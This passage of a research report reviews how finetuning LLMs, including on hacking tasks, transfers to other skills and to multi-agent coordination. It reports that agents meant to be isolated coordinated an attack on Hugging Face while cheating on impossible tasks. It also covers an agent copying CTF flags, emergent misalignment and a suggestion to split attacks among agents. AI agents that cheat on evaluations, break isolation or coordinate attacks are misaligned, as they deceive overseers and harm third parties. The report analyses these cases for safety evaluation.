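Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, trained the passing on of information directly. Two to four agents had to choose the best of four options from a table of ratings, but each could see only part of the table. A program calculated how likely each agent should think the correct option was, given what it knew. It then measured the team's uncertainty as

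Φ = −Σ log₂ Pᵢ(correct option),

summed over the agents. If a message raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates, Φ falls by two bits and the sender earns a reward. Repeating something everyone knows earns nothing, and the program penalised invented ratings. Agents also earned rewards for asking useful questions and for using what they had learned.

Chen and colleagues trained three small models this way and tested them on seven different group tasks. The average score rose by 4.5 points for Qwen3 8B, 3.5 for Qwen3 4B and 4.0 for Gemma 3 4B. RL that rewarded only the team's final answer raised the average by at most 1.6 points. When the models took general tests alone, their scores changed by less than one point, so like Park and colleagues' models, they improved in groups without getting noticeably better individually.

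Their behaviour also changed slightly. Across the three models, the share of conversations in which an agent ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. Needless repetition stayed at about 85%.

### Training one agent to direct others

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to divide work among copies of itself. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), RL changed only the orchestrator, the agent that creates sub-agents and assigns them tasks. The sub-agents were earlier versions of the model, kept fixed because a final result doesn't show which of many agents was responsible for it.

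Early in training, the orchestrator earned extra rewards for starting sub-agents and for subtasks they finished. The first reward discouraged it from doing everything itself, and the second from starting sub-agents needlessly. Moonshot gradually reduced both to zero, leaving only the reward for the result. It also limited "critical steps", the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. If three sub-agents split 60 steps of work into 40, 10 and 10, the stage takes 41 critical steps, including one by the orchestrator, compared with 21 for an even split.

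On a test of wide-ranging web searches, the group of agents scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and worked up to 4.5 times faster. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* model card reports that on BrowseComp, another search test, a single agent scored 60.6% and the group scored 78.4%. But a single agent that managed its working memory better scored 74.9%, so most of the gain didn't require a group.

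These figures compare a single agent with multiple agents after training. They don't show how well the model directed sub-agents before training, although its accuracy and its use of parallel agents both rose during training. The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found no other company that had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator with RL.

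Dividing a task among agents can also lower performance. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026), one trained agent scored 66.9% on a task that combined reading and writing, while a trained team scored 58.9%. The team beat the single agent only when training also taught its agents to track whether their partners were ready, which raised its score to 73.0%.

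### 1,200 agents on a message board

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated on a far larger scale than the agents in any of these experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks in the ExploitGym hacking test and were looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack.

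All four kinds of coordination appeared. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. The agents set up mailboxes and file sharing. A second agent reproduced a method of reading Hugging Face's files before hundreds of others switched to the attack. The agents coordinated joint actions with messages such as HOLD and VETO, though one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run.

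The group also wasted much of its effort on a shared mistake. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they assumed that a scorer would read their records and reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, and says the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

The incident shows that capable agents can coordinate, but not that finetuning taught them to. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, which might explain their behaviour, but METR's remit did not include investigating this. There was also no comparable group of agents without that training. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model working on similar tasks, which may be why they understood each other's very short messages. A mixed team might have found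 this harder.

### Why a team can be less careful than one agent

Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. The safety score was the share of cases the program caught.

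With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. Neither a model's behaviour on its own nor its teams' behaviour on one task therefore reliably predicts how its teams will behave on another task.

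Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part, so teams tested the whole program less often and were less likely to fix a harm they had noticed. Across all the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher on safety than the teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found a harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker in the news task. Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

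In the basic team, the programmers couldn't message each other, so the team's structure accounts for some of the failure. The teams' programs also cost less to run, which means the teams traded off the two goals differently rather than simply building worse software. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't finetune any models, so their results show how coordination can fail but not whether training causes the failure. An attacker might still benefit from splitting an attack among agents, since an agent that handles one small part may be less likely to object to the whole.

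### The missing experiment

A direct test would take one model before and after hacking training and run each version alone, as several separate copies and as a team. It would include security tasks and unrelated ones, with a control model that had trained on something else. If T is the team's score and S is the score of the same number of separate copies with the same total budget, the effect of training on coordination is

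(T_after − S_after) − (T_before − S_before).

Suppose the separate copies improve from 40% to 70% and the team from 45% to 72%. The team is 27 points better at hacking, but the benefit of working together has shrunk from 5 points to 2. Some of the shrinkage could be because higher scores leave less room for improvement, so the evaluator should also count the four kinds of coordination directly. Tasks that no agent can finish alone would also help, such as a network in which each agent can reach only one machine and needs passwords that the others find.

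Researchers could put one trained copy into a team of untrained ones to see whether it helps its partners or just does more of the work itself. For tasks unrelated to hacking, they could use Chen and colleagues' seven tests, which are easy enough for Qwen3 4B, the model PrivEsc-LLM 4B was trained from. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that hacking practice would raise a team's score on familiar attacks, mainly by making each member more skilled, but might lower its score on unfamiliar work.

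## What happens to the model's other abilities?

Training a model on hacking changes parameters that it also uses to translate, write reports and answer medical questions, so the training can make the model worse at those tasks. The simplest forms of SFT and RL do nothing to prevent this, because their loss or reward measures only performance on the new task. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

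In the experiments in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Such a loss can hurt even someone who only wants the new skill. In one test, the model must solve a mathematics problem while obeying an extra rule, such as using only lowercase letters, so a model that has forgotten how to follow instructions fails even if its solution is right. A hacking agent can fail in the same way, as a small software-repair model did on CTFs.

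### SFT and RL when the rules change

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it with one rule changed in each. In a card game, the model had to make 24 using arithmetic on the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training but had to say "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

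The table shows success rates for the card game and the share of correct steps for navigation, all under the changed rule.

| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, with images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT made the model worse in all four tests and RL made it better, though only slightly in the card game. The model could probably still navigate after SFT, even though its navigation score collapsed. A model that keeps answering "north" when only "left" and "right" count would also score close to zero. The model also needed some SFT to learn a stable answer format before RL could improve it.

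In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for effects much further from the training task. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. This base model had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. For SFT, they used correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, and for RL, they used the same problems. Each row of the table is an average of four tests.

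| Type of test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning, such as science and programming | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.)

SFT and RL both greatly improved the model's mathematics. But SFT more than halved its average score on the tasks that need little reasoning, while RL raised it. SFT also lowered its score on programming, which does need reasoning, from 29.7% to 21.9%, while RL raised it to 40.6%. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast between SFT and RL among more than 20 published reasoning models, though those models also differed in size, training data and starting model.

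### Staying close to the model's own answers

A likely reason is that RL trains a model on answers it already gives, while SFT trains it on somebody else's. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how far training moves a model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p₀(y) · ln(p₀(y) / p(y)),

where p₀(y) and p(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training.

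Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The starting model answers A 40% of the time and B 20%, and is wrong the other 40%. RL rewards both correct answers, so the model might end up with 65% A, 33% B and 2% wrong. If a teacher always answers B, SFT might leave the model with 1% A, 97% B and 2% wrong. Both versions are right 98% of the time, but D is about 0.90 after RL and 2.36 after SFT. SFT moved the model much further for the same score because it also trained the model to stop answering A, which was correct.

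To test this idea, Shenfeld and colleagues took a tiny network that could sort handwritten digits into even and odd and recognise clothing, and trained it further on the digits alone. The divergence between the network's outputs on the digits before and after this training accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. In experiments with language models, the figure was 71%.

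They also worked out which correct labels would change the tiny network the least. When they used those labels for SFT, the network forgot even less than it did with RL. RL's advantage seems to come from the answers it trains on, and SFT can have the same advantage with suitable examples. Someone who wants a hacking model that is still good at other work could have the model solve exercises itself, then train it on its successful solutions instead of other people's write-ups.

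However, staying close doesn't guarantee that a model keeps all its other abilities. Liu and colleagues at Meta found that RL in one text-based environment lowered a small model's scores in all the others.

### Was the comparison fair to SFT?

RL usually gets more data than SFT in these comparisons. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse, but it trained on only one correct solution per problem, while RL trained on eight attempts.

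When the team gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, SFT did almost as well as RL. Adding about 98,000 failed attempts made it roughly match RL, perhaps because failed attempts often contain some sound steps. The best mixture beat RL, but 90% of it came from a model already trained with RL, so this SFT didn't replace RL. Its success fits Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, since the examples came from a model closely related to the one being trained.

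Stopping training early can also make SFT look worse. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 worked mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, much as Huan and colleagues had found. After eight passes, its instruction-following score had risen from 64.2% to 68.9%, and its programming score from 37.5% to 55.1%.

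Training on lower-quality solutions cut the programming score to 20.4%. Weaker models also gained less from the good solutions, and tended to copy their length without learning the habits that made them work, such as checking a result. Even the successful training made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

An evaluator who measures forgetting at only one point in training could therefore overestimate or underestimate it, because the model may still be in an early dip or may already have overfitted, as happened in the Vienna study of privilege escalation.

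### The same mathematics, opposite effects

The effect also depends on the starting model. In the October 2026 study that gave models 1,024 attempts per problem, Cheng and colleagues also measured how the same RL on mathematics changed scores on 14 tests in other subjects. On eight of the 14, the score rose for one of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B and fell for the other. The table gives some of the scores.

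| Test | Qwen, before → after RL | Gemma, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| Competitive programming (CodeContests) | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0% → 63.5% | 76.5% → 68.1% |
| Calling tools (ToolUse) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
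| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 11.8% → 53.6% | 52.3% → 78.6% |

The contrast is partly because Qwen started as a base model, whereas Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and had less to gain from practice at answering questions. The two ended up almost equally good at planning. Gemma also improved much less at mathematics itself, gaining 2.5 points on AIME 2024 compared with Qwen's 18.8.

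But the starting point can't explain everything, since Qwen got worse at calling tools while Gemma got better. In one example, Qwen originally made a single correct request for facts about axolotls. After RL, it still made the correct request but didn't stop there. It wrote a made-up reply and repeated the request, so the scorer marked it wrong.

Other losses look more like errors of judgement. For example, the starting model correctly rejected a claim that the magazine *First for Women* was older than one published in the 1840s, but after RL it accepted the claim.

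SFT on mathematics did more damage. Gemma's scores fell on all 14 tests and Qwen's on ten. The teacher was another Qwen model, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that its methods were closer to what the Qwen student already did. Both students scored exactly 0% on a test that asks only for "Yes" or "No". A model that guessed should get many of those right, so the score probably reflects answers in the wrong form, and the underlying ability may have survived. (The team also stopped SFT after one and a half passes, when the scores may not have recovered from an early dip.)

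These results also cast doubt on some of the gains Huan and colleagues reported. Both teams trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics from the same source, but Huan and colleagues found that RL slightly improved instruction following, while Cheng and colleagues found that RL lowered it by almost 7 points. Before training, the model scored 10.7% on the planning test in Huan and colleagues' study and 54.3% in Cheng and colleagues'. If Huan and colleagues had measured the higher starting score, their average gain from RL on other reasoning would have been about 10 points instead of 21.

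### Which fields benefit from outside practice?

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5 7B and 32B on 3,000 examples from one of six fields at a time, then tested each version on all six. The models readily improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other fields. On logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" (working out what a program does without running it), they mostly improved only when trained on the same kind of task.

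The team attributes this to pretraining coverage. Qwen2.5's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so RL on almost anything might make the model better at using what it learned from that data. The data probably included far fewer logic grids, so training in another field has less existing skill to bring out. Earlier experiments support part of this explanation, because rewarding Qwen models at random also improved their mathematics, and random rewards can't teach new mathematics.

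Training mainly on mathematics can help very little with an unfamiliar puzzle, as a comparison of finished models shows. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. The team trained a 7B model on all six fields, including these puzzles, and it scored 39.4 out of 100. Two models that other researchers had trained from the same starting model, mainly on mathematics, scored 1.0 and 0.6, although both beat the mixed model on a standard mathematics test. Larger versions showed the same pattern, with the mixed model scoring 45.2 and the others about 1.

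Coverage is still a hypothesis, because the team inferred it from the general character of the fields and didn't measure it. Difficulty could explain some of the pattern. Even within mathematics and programming, outside practice helped much more on easy tests than on hard ones, and several of the logic and simulation tests were very hard for the starting model.

The difficulty of the training problems also matters. After the team trained the 7B model on harder mathematics problems, the model scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024 than after training on a mixture of easy and hard ones, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test. A trainer who selects the hardest problems to get the strongest specialist may therefore weaken the model's other abilities more.

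*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports results that don't fit neatly with the coverage hypothesis. The researchers built more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers, then used RL to train the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of puzzle at a time.

| Practised category | Tested category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
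| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Logic | Cognition (mostly patterns and shapes) | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Games | Cognition | 11.6% | 24.7% |
| Logic | Graphs | 19.8% | 28.9% |
| Algebra | Games | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Algebra | ARC (abstract patterns on grids) | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Games | ARC | 6.5% | 4.3% |

The large gains in algebra fit the hypothesis, since pretraining covers algebra well. The gains on cognition puzzles fit less well. These tasks are artificial and should need their own training, but the model's score on them more than doubled after training in another category. In both studies, training on other tasks helped little on ARC.

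Some of the gains may come from learning to format answers correctly. The training gave a small extra reward for the correct format, and a model that starts at 0.8% in geometry may be formatting its answers incorrectly as well as getting them wrong. The effect also depended on the model. Training on generated mathematics puzzles raised Qwen's score on MATH, a standard test, by 9.7 points, but a similarly sized Llama model gained only 1.1.

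If it matters how often a skill appears in the pretraining data, hacking practice is more likely to improve ordinary programming than skills that seldom appear in public text. A gain in programming after hacking practice would then be weak evidence of broad new ability, since practice in many other subjects might have produced it too. None of these studies trained a model on hacking, so they don't test this prediction.

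### A security model that seemed to gain 45 points

Foundation AI, a research group at Cisco, has published a more direct test of security training. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for security analysts with 8 billion parameters. The group started with Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, continued its pretraining on 8 billion tokens about security, then used SFT on about two million examples, and finally RL. The security tests cover knowledge and analysis, such as matching a flaw to its type, and don't include breaking into anything.

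RL improved some security scores by 6 to 10 points and barely changed most of the others. The largest gains came on two general tests, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The model gained 36 points on one and 45 on the other, although the RL data included neither test. Yang and colleagues present this as evidence that RL developed general reasoning abilities.

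A comparison with an ordinary Llama model suggests a more modest reading. The report doesn't give scores for the original pretrained Llama, so the table uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version Meta trained to follow instructions.

| Test | Ordinary Llama | Security model after SFT | Security model after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 49.6% | 24.4% | 60.5% |
| HotpotQA | 54.1% | 9.6% | 54.8% |
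| Following instructions (IFEval) | 86.2% | 71.0% | 83.7% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 67.4% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 47.9% | 33.1% | 43.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 82.3% | 82.3% | 79.9% |

On HotpotQA, the model's 45-point gain only brought it level with an ordinary Llama. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the model started about 25 points behind the ordinary Llama, so its 36-point gain put it only about 11 points ahead. Each score has a stated uncertainty of about three points, so this lead is probably real.

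The group's earlier security model supports this reading. It started from the same security-trained base but had different training afterwards, and it scored 58.4% on HotpotQA. The base must therefore have kept the ability to answer well after training on the security texts. The low score of 9.6% came from the SFT stage, which either suppressed that ability or failed to train the model to use it. Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores after SFT mainly to poor instruction following.

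RL then trained the model on instruction following and mathematics as well as security, so we can't credit the recovery to security practice. Likewise, more than half of the SFT examples were about subjects other than security. A version trained only on the security material would show more clearly how that training affects other abilities.

Outside security, the finished model is about as capable overall as an ordinary Llama. It is slightly worse at mathematics and perhaps programming, and better at some questions that draw on several documents. People would probably also prefer its answers, judging by a test on which it scored 62.6% and the ordinary Llama scored 25.4%. The model already had most of that advantage after SFT, which used examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model.

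### A change in conduct

Finetuning can also change how a model behaves without making it more or less skilled. Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts, the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on unrelated subjects, but models trained on secure code, or on insecure code requested for teaching, did not. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes. One explanation, which *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues, is that a model can fit the examples more easily by becoming generally malicious than by learning to misbehave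 only in code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was very sensitive to minor features of the data, and that differences in answer length explained most of an apparently instant cure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) described the cause as still contested and warned that the usual scores can confuse misconduct with a general loss of ability. The teaching examples suggest that clearly authorised hacking exercises may be less likely to cause emergent misalignment than code that secretly harms its user, but Betley and colleagues didn't test such exercises in their experiment.

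## How is transfer measured, and how can the measurement mislead?

The same finetuning can look helpful or harmful depending on how the evaluator runs the test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and a version of it that other researchers had finetuned on programming. Each model had to fix 500 faults in real software. With the sampling settings recommended for each model, finetuning appeared to raise the score from 23.9% to 34.4%. When they set both models' temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its next token) to zero, finetuning appeared to lower the score from 22.3% to 19.2%.

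### Designing the experiment

A sound experiment tests a model before and after finetuning with the same harness, tools and limits. Changing the harness alone can affect scores more than most training does. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the programming model Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of tasks in one harness and 34.9% in another.

Researchers should also run the starting model themselves instead of copying a published score. On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, Mehta and colleagues compared the score of their finetuned Kimi K2.7 Code with the starting model's published score of 31.0%. When they ran the starting model in the same harness, it scored 26.5%. The gain is 12.4 points over the published score and 16.9 points over the score they measured, and only the larger gain is statistically significant by itself.

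Identical runs also give different results. Bjarnason and colleagues ran every combination of model, harness and temperature ten times, and the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the results repeatable. A gain of two or three points, measured with one run before training and one after, may therefore be chance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a gain of two points takes about nine runs, and detecting a gain of one point about 36. (Halving the random error takes four times as many runs.)

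Testing a model more times doesn't show whether training another one the same way would produce an equally good model. To find out, researchers have to repeat the training with different random choices. Normann and colleagues did this for the SFT stage of their privilege escalation model. Three training runs averaged 76.1% on the reserved practice machines, with a spread of only 0.8 points. Most teams train once, because RL on long tasks is expensive.

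The experiment also needs a second copy of the starting model as a control, finetuned by the same method on an equal amount of unrelated data. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of office tasks before hacking practice and 32% afterwards. If a copy that practised chemistry questions instead reaches 29%, the hacking content accounts for only 3 of the 12 points gained. The control should practise in the same harness, so it has the same chance to learn how the tools work.

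### How far is the test from the training?

A gain is weak evidence of transfer until we know how similar the test tasks are to the practice tasks. The table lists four kinds of test, from most to least similar to the practice tasks.

| Distance from training | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New instances of practised tasks | Privilege escalation on new machines with familiar kinds of mistake | 100 of 100 runs succeeded |
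| Held-out families | The Docker scenario for the same model | 2 of 10 runs succeeded |
| Other benchmarks in the same field | Practice on CTF-Dojo, test on other CTF collections | 22.0% → 31.9% |
| Other fields | Practice on office work, test on software repair | 20.5% → 26.3% |

Success on new instances shows that the model didn't just memorise its exercises. Success on held-out families of exercises shows that it learned something more general within the collection, though the exercises may still share an author, a format and a harness. An outside benchmark removes those similarities, and a test in another field also changes the subject.

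A test can be close to the training data in one respect and far from it in another. Mehta and colleagues list how each of their six benchmarks departs from the training data. Terminal-Bench 2.1 uses a familiar type of task in an unfamiliar harness, DeepSWE requires larger features in the familiar harness, and SWE-Marathon has both a new harness and much longer tasks. The smallest gain, 4.7 points, came on SWE-Bench Pro, one of the two benchmarks closest to the training data. A one-point gain doesn't represent the same improvement on every test, so this result doesn't show that distance helped.

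### Points, gaps and ratios

The simplest measure of transfer is the gain in percentage points:

gain = score after − score before.

It is easy to understand, but it is limited by the starting score. A model that starts at 90% can't gain more than 10 points. A second measure therefore divides the gain by the room there was for improvement:

share of gap recovered = (tuned − start) / (ceiling − start).

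Normann and colleagues' model improved from 40.8% to 93.3% on a test where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100%. Training closed about 89% of the gap between the model's original score and 100% (52.5 of 59.2 percentage points).

The measured transfer depends on which score is used as the ceiling. With Gemma 4 31B's score of 80.8% as the ceiling, the same result would give 1.31. A perfect score isn't always possible. Mehta and colleagues counted one of the 20 SWE-Marathon tasks as a failure for both models because they didn't have the chip it needed.

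The share of the gap closed is also hard to compare across benchmarks because the unsolved tasks differ. Mehta and colleagues' 14.6-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 closed 45% of the gap. Their 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon closed only 21%, because the starting model had solved almost nothing there. Transfer to Terminal-Bench was not necessarily twice as strong, since the remaining tasks on one benchmark may need a little more care, while those on another may need weeks of expert work.

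Huan and colleagues proposed a transferability index, which compares improvement in other fields to improvement in the field of training. They first calculate the average relative gain for each group of tests,

ΔR = average of (after − before) / before,

and then divide:

TI = 100 · ΔR(other tests) / ΔR(tests in the trained field).

A positive index is supposed to mean that the training transferred. But relative gains become very large when a starting score is low, and the index becomes very large when the model has learned little in the trained field. Both happened in Huan and colleagues' results. They trained one version of Qwen3-14B-Base by SFT on mathematics solutions from a teacher model whose extended reasoning was switched off. This version learned much less mathematics than the others, yet it has by far the highest index for other reasoning, 741.5. The RL version, which improved more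 on both groups of tests, has an index of 79.6.

Most of the index value of 741.5 comes from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, a relative gain of 548%. Without that test, the index would be about −25. If the starting score on that test were 54.3%, as Cheng and colleagues measured for the same model, the index would be about 20. The paper reports values of 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT with full reasoning, but applying the formula to the scores in the same table gives about 84 and 86, which reverses their order. The index can also be positive for a model that got worse at everything, because dividing one loss by another gives a positive number.

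Whatever summary researchers prefer, they should print the scores before and after training, so that readers can calculate the others.

### Two tests, two different winners

In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) compared two finetuned models on tests close to their training and on tests further from it. One model did better on the closer tests, and the other did better on the more distant ones. The team wanted to teach Qwen3-8B to use the built-in features of Unix systems such as Linux. Many command-line exercises are really programming exercises, which a model can solve with little knowledge of the operating system.

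Each unix-ctf task hides a flag using one such feature. In one task, a file contains only the words "nothing to see here", and the flag is in an extended attribute, a label that Linux keeps outside the file's contents. Claude Opus 4.7 invented hiding places, and a smaller Claude model turned them into reusable scripts. Automatic checks then confirmed that a plain text search couldn't find the flag and that a recovery script could. This produced 155 techniques.

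The team held out 15 techniques for testing and used the rest for RL. Every practice machine contained eight flags, so an attempt that found only one still earned a reward. Each flag earned 15 points, while each turn and each wrong answer subtracted one. The team trained one version of the model with RL alone and gave the other a short round of SFT first, on 492 successful attempts by Claude Haiku, intended only as practice with the harness's format.

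In the nearer test, each version attempted each held-out technique 15 times. The outside test was InterCode-CTF, 100 challenges from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students.

| Version | Held-out techniques, 225 attempts | InterCode-CTF, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26 (11.6%) | 23 |
| RL only | 62 (27.6%) | 32 |
| SFT, then RL | 98 (43.6%) | 23 |

The version with SFT did better than the other version on the held-out techniques, but no better than the untrained model on InterCode-CTF. The training rewards would also have suggested that the version with SFT was better, since they peaked at 27.0 for that version and never rose above 1.45 for the other.

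The improvement on held-out techniques is far too large to be explained by chance variation between attempts, but many of the 15 techniques, which Bradway and colleagues describe as whole families, closely resemble some of the 140 available in training. For example, the model never practised the checksum SHA-256, but it could practise MD5, which works much the same way for this purpose. Similarly, zstd compression was held out, while gzip, bzip2 and xz were available.

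The held-out techniques may also have leaked into the training data. The team kept them out of RL, but the paper doesn't say whether the SFT records included them. It prints two of Claude Haiku's successful attempts, one of which solves a held-out technique by finding a flag in a system mailbox. If the SFT records included such attempts, the 43.6% would partly measure imitation of known solutions. That could also explain why the advantage disappeared on the outside benchmark.

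### Is 32 really better than 23?

The rise from 23 to 32 tasks on InterCode-CTF looks like the best evidence of transfer in the study. A simple two-sample test compares the difference with the amount of random variation we would expect. Across both versions, the model solved 55 of 200 tasks, or 27.5%, so

z = (0.32 − 0.23) / √(0.275 · 0.725 · (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.09 / 0.063 ≈ 1.4.

Researchers usually require a z of at least 1.96. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about 15% of the time. The two trained versions also scored 32 and 23, so the reversed ranking could be due to chance too.

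Both models attempted the same tasks, so a paired test suits the data better. Both solved 15 tasks, only the starting model solved 8, only the trained model solved 17, and neither solved the other 60. If training had made no difference, each of the 25 tasks that only one model solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 8 would then happen about 11% of the time. This evidence is a little stronger but still inconclusive.

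Bradway and colleagues emphasise a gain of 33 percentage points in forensics, where the RL-only version solved six of 15 tasks, up from one. By an exact test, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The forensics gain is also the largest change among six categories, and the largest of six random changes will usually look impressive.

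The version with SFT solved 23 tasks, as many as the starting model, but it had lost 11 of the original tasks and gained 11 others. The lost tasks were mostly trivial decoding exercises and the gained ones were harder, so Bradway and colleagues conclude that training redistributed the model's abilities. A model could therefore become more dangerous without its score changing, for example by getting worse at reading simple ciphers and better at taking programs apart.

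However, chance alone can produce the same pattern. A model that solves 46 of the 100 tasks half the time and never solves the other 54 would average 23 successes per run. From one run to the next, it would lose 11.5 tasks and gain 11.5 on average. Running the starting model twice and counting the tasks whose results differ would give an estimate of how many changes are due to chance. Bradway and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They also trained each version only once and had no control model.

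### Leaked answers and unearned flags

The effect of leaked test answers depends on when the model saw them. If they were in the pretraining data, the scores before and after finetuning are both too high, which leaves less room for improvement. If they were in the finetuning data, only the later score is too high, and the gain from memorized answers looks like transfer.

Models remember some answers from picoCTF. *Reveree* (2026) gave models the descriptions of 27 picoCTF challenges without any of the files, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for two of them (7.4%). No model did so for any of 61 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a harder collection.

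The researchers also renamed challenges that the models had already solved. GPT-5 then failed 30% of the NYU challenges it had solved under their original names. This figure overstates its dependence on the names, because the researchers ran each challenge only once. A model that solves a challenge half the time would often fail on a second attempt even if the name stayed the same.

An agent with web access can also find answers during the test. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave a hacking agent a search tool, and its score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs showed 71 attempts at cheating, and in 63 of them the agent tried to copy the flag directly. In one case it installed a public software package that contained the benchmark's flags and read the one it needed. If a finetuned model has learned to search more, an improvement like this could look like better hacking.

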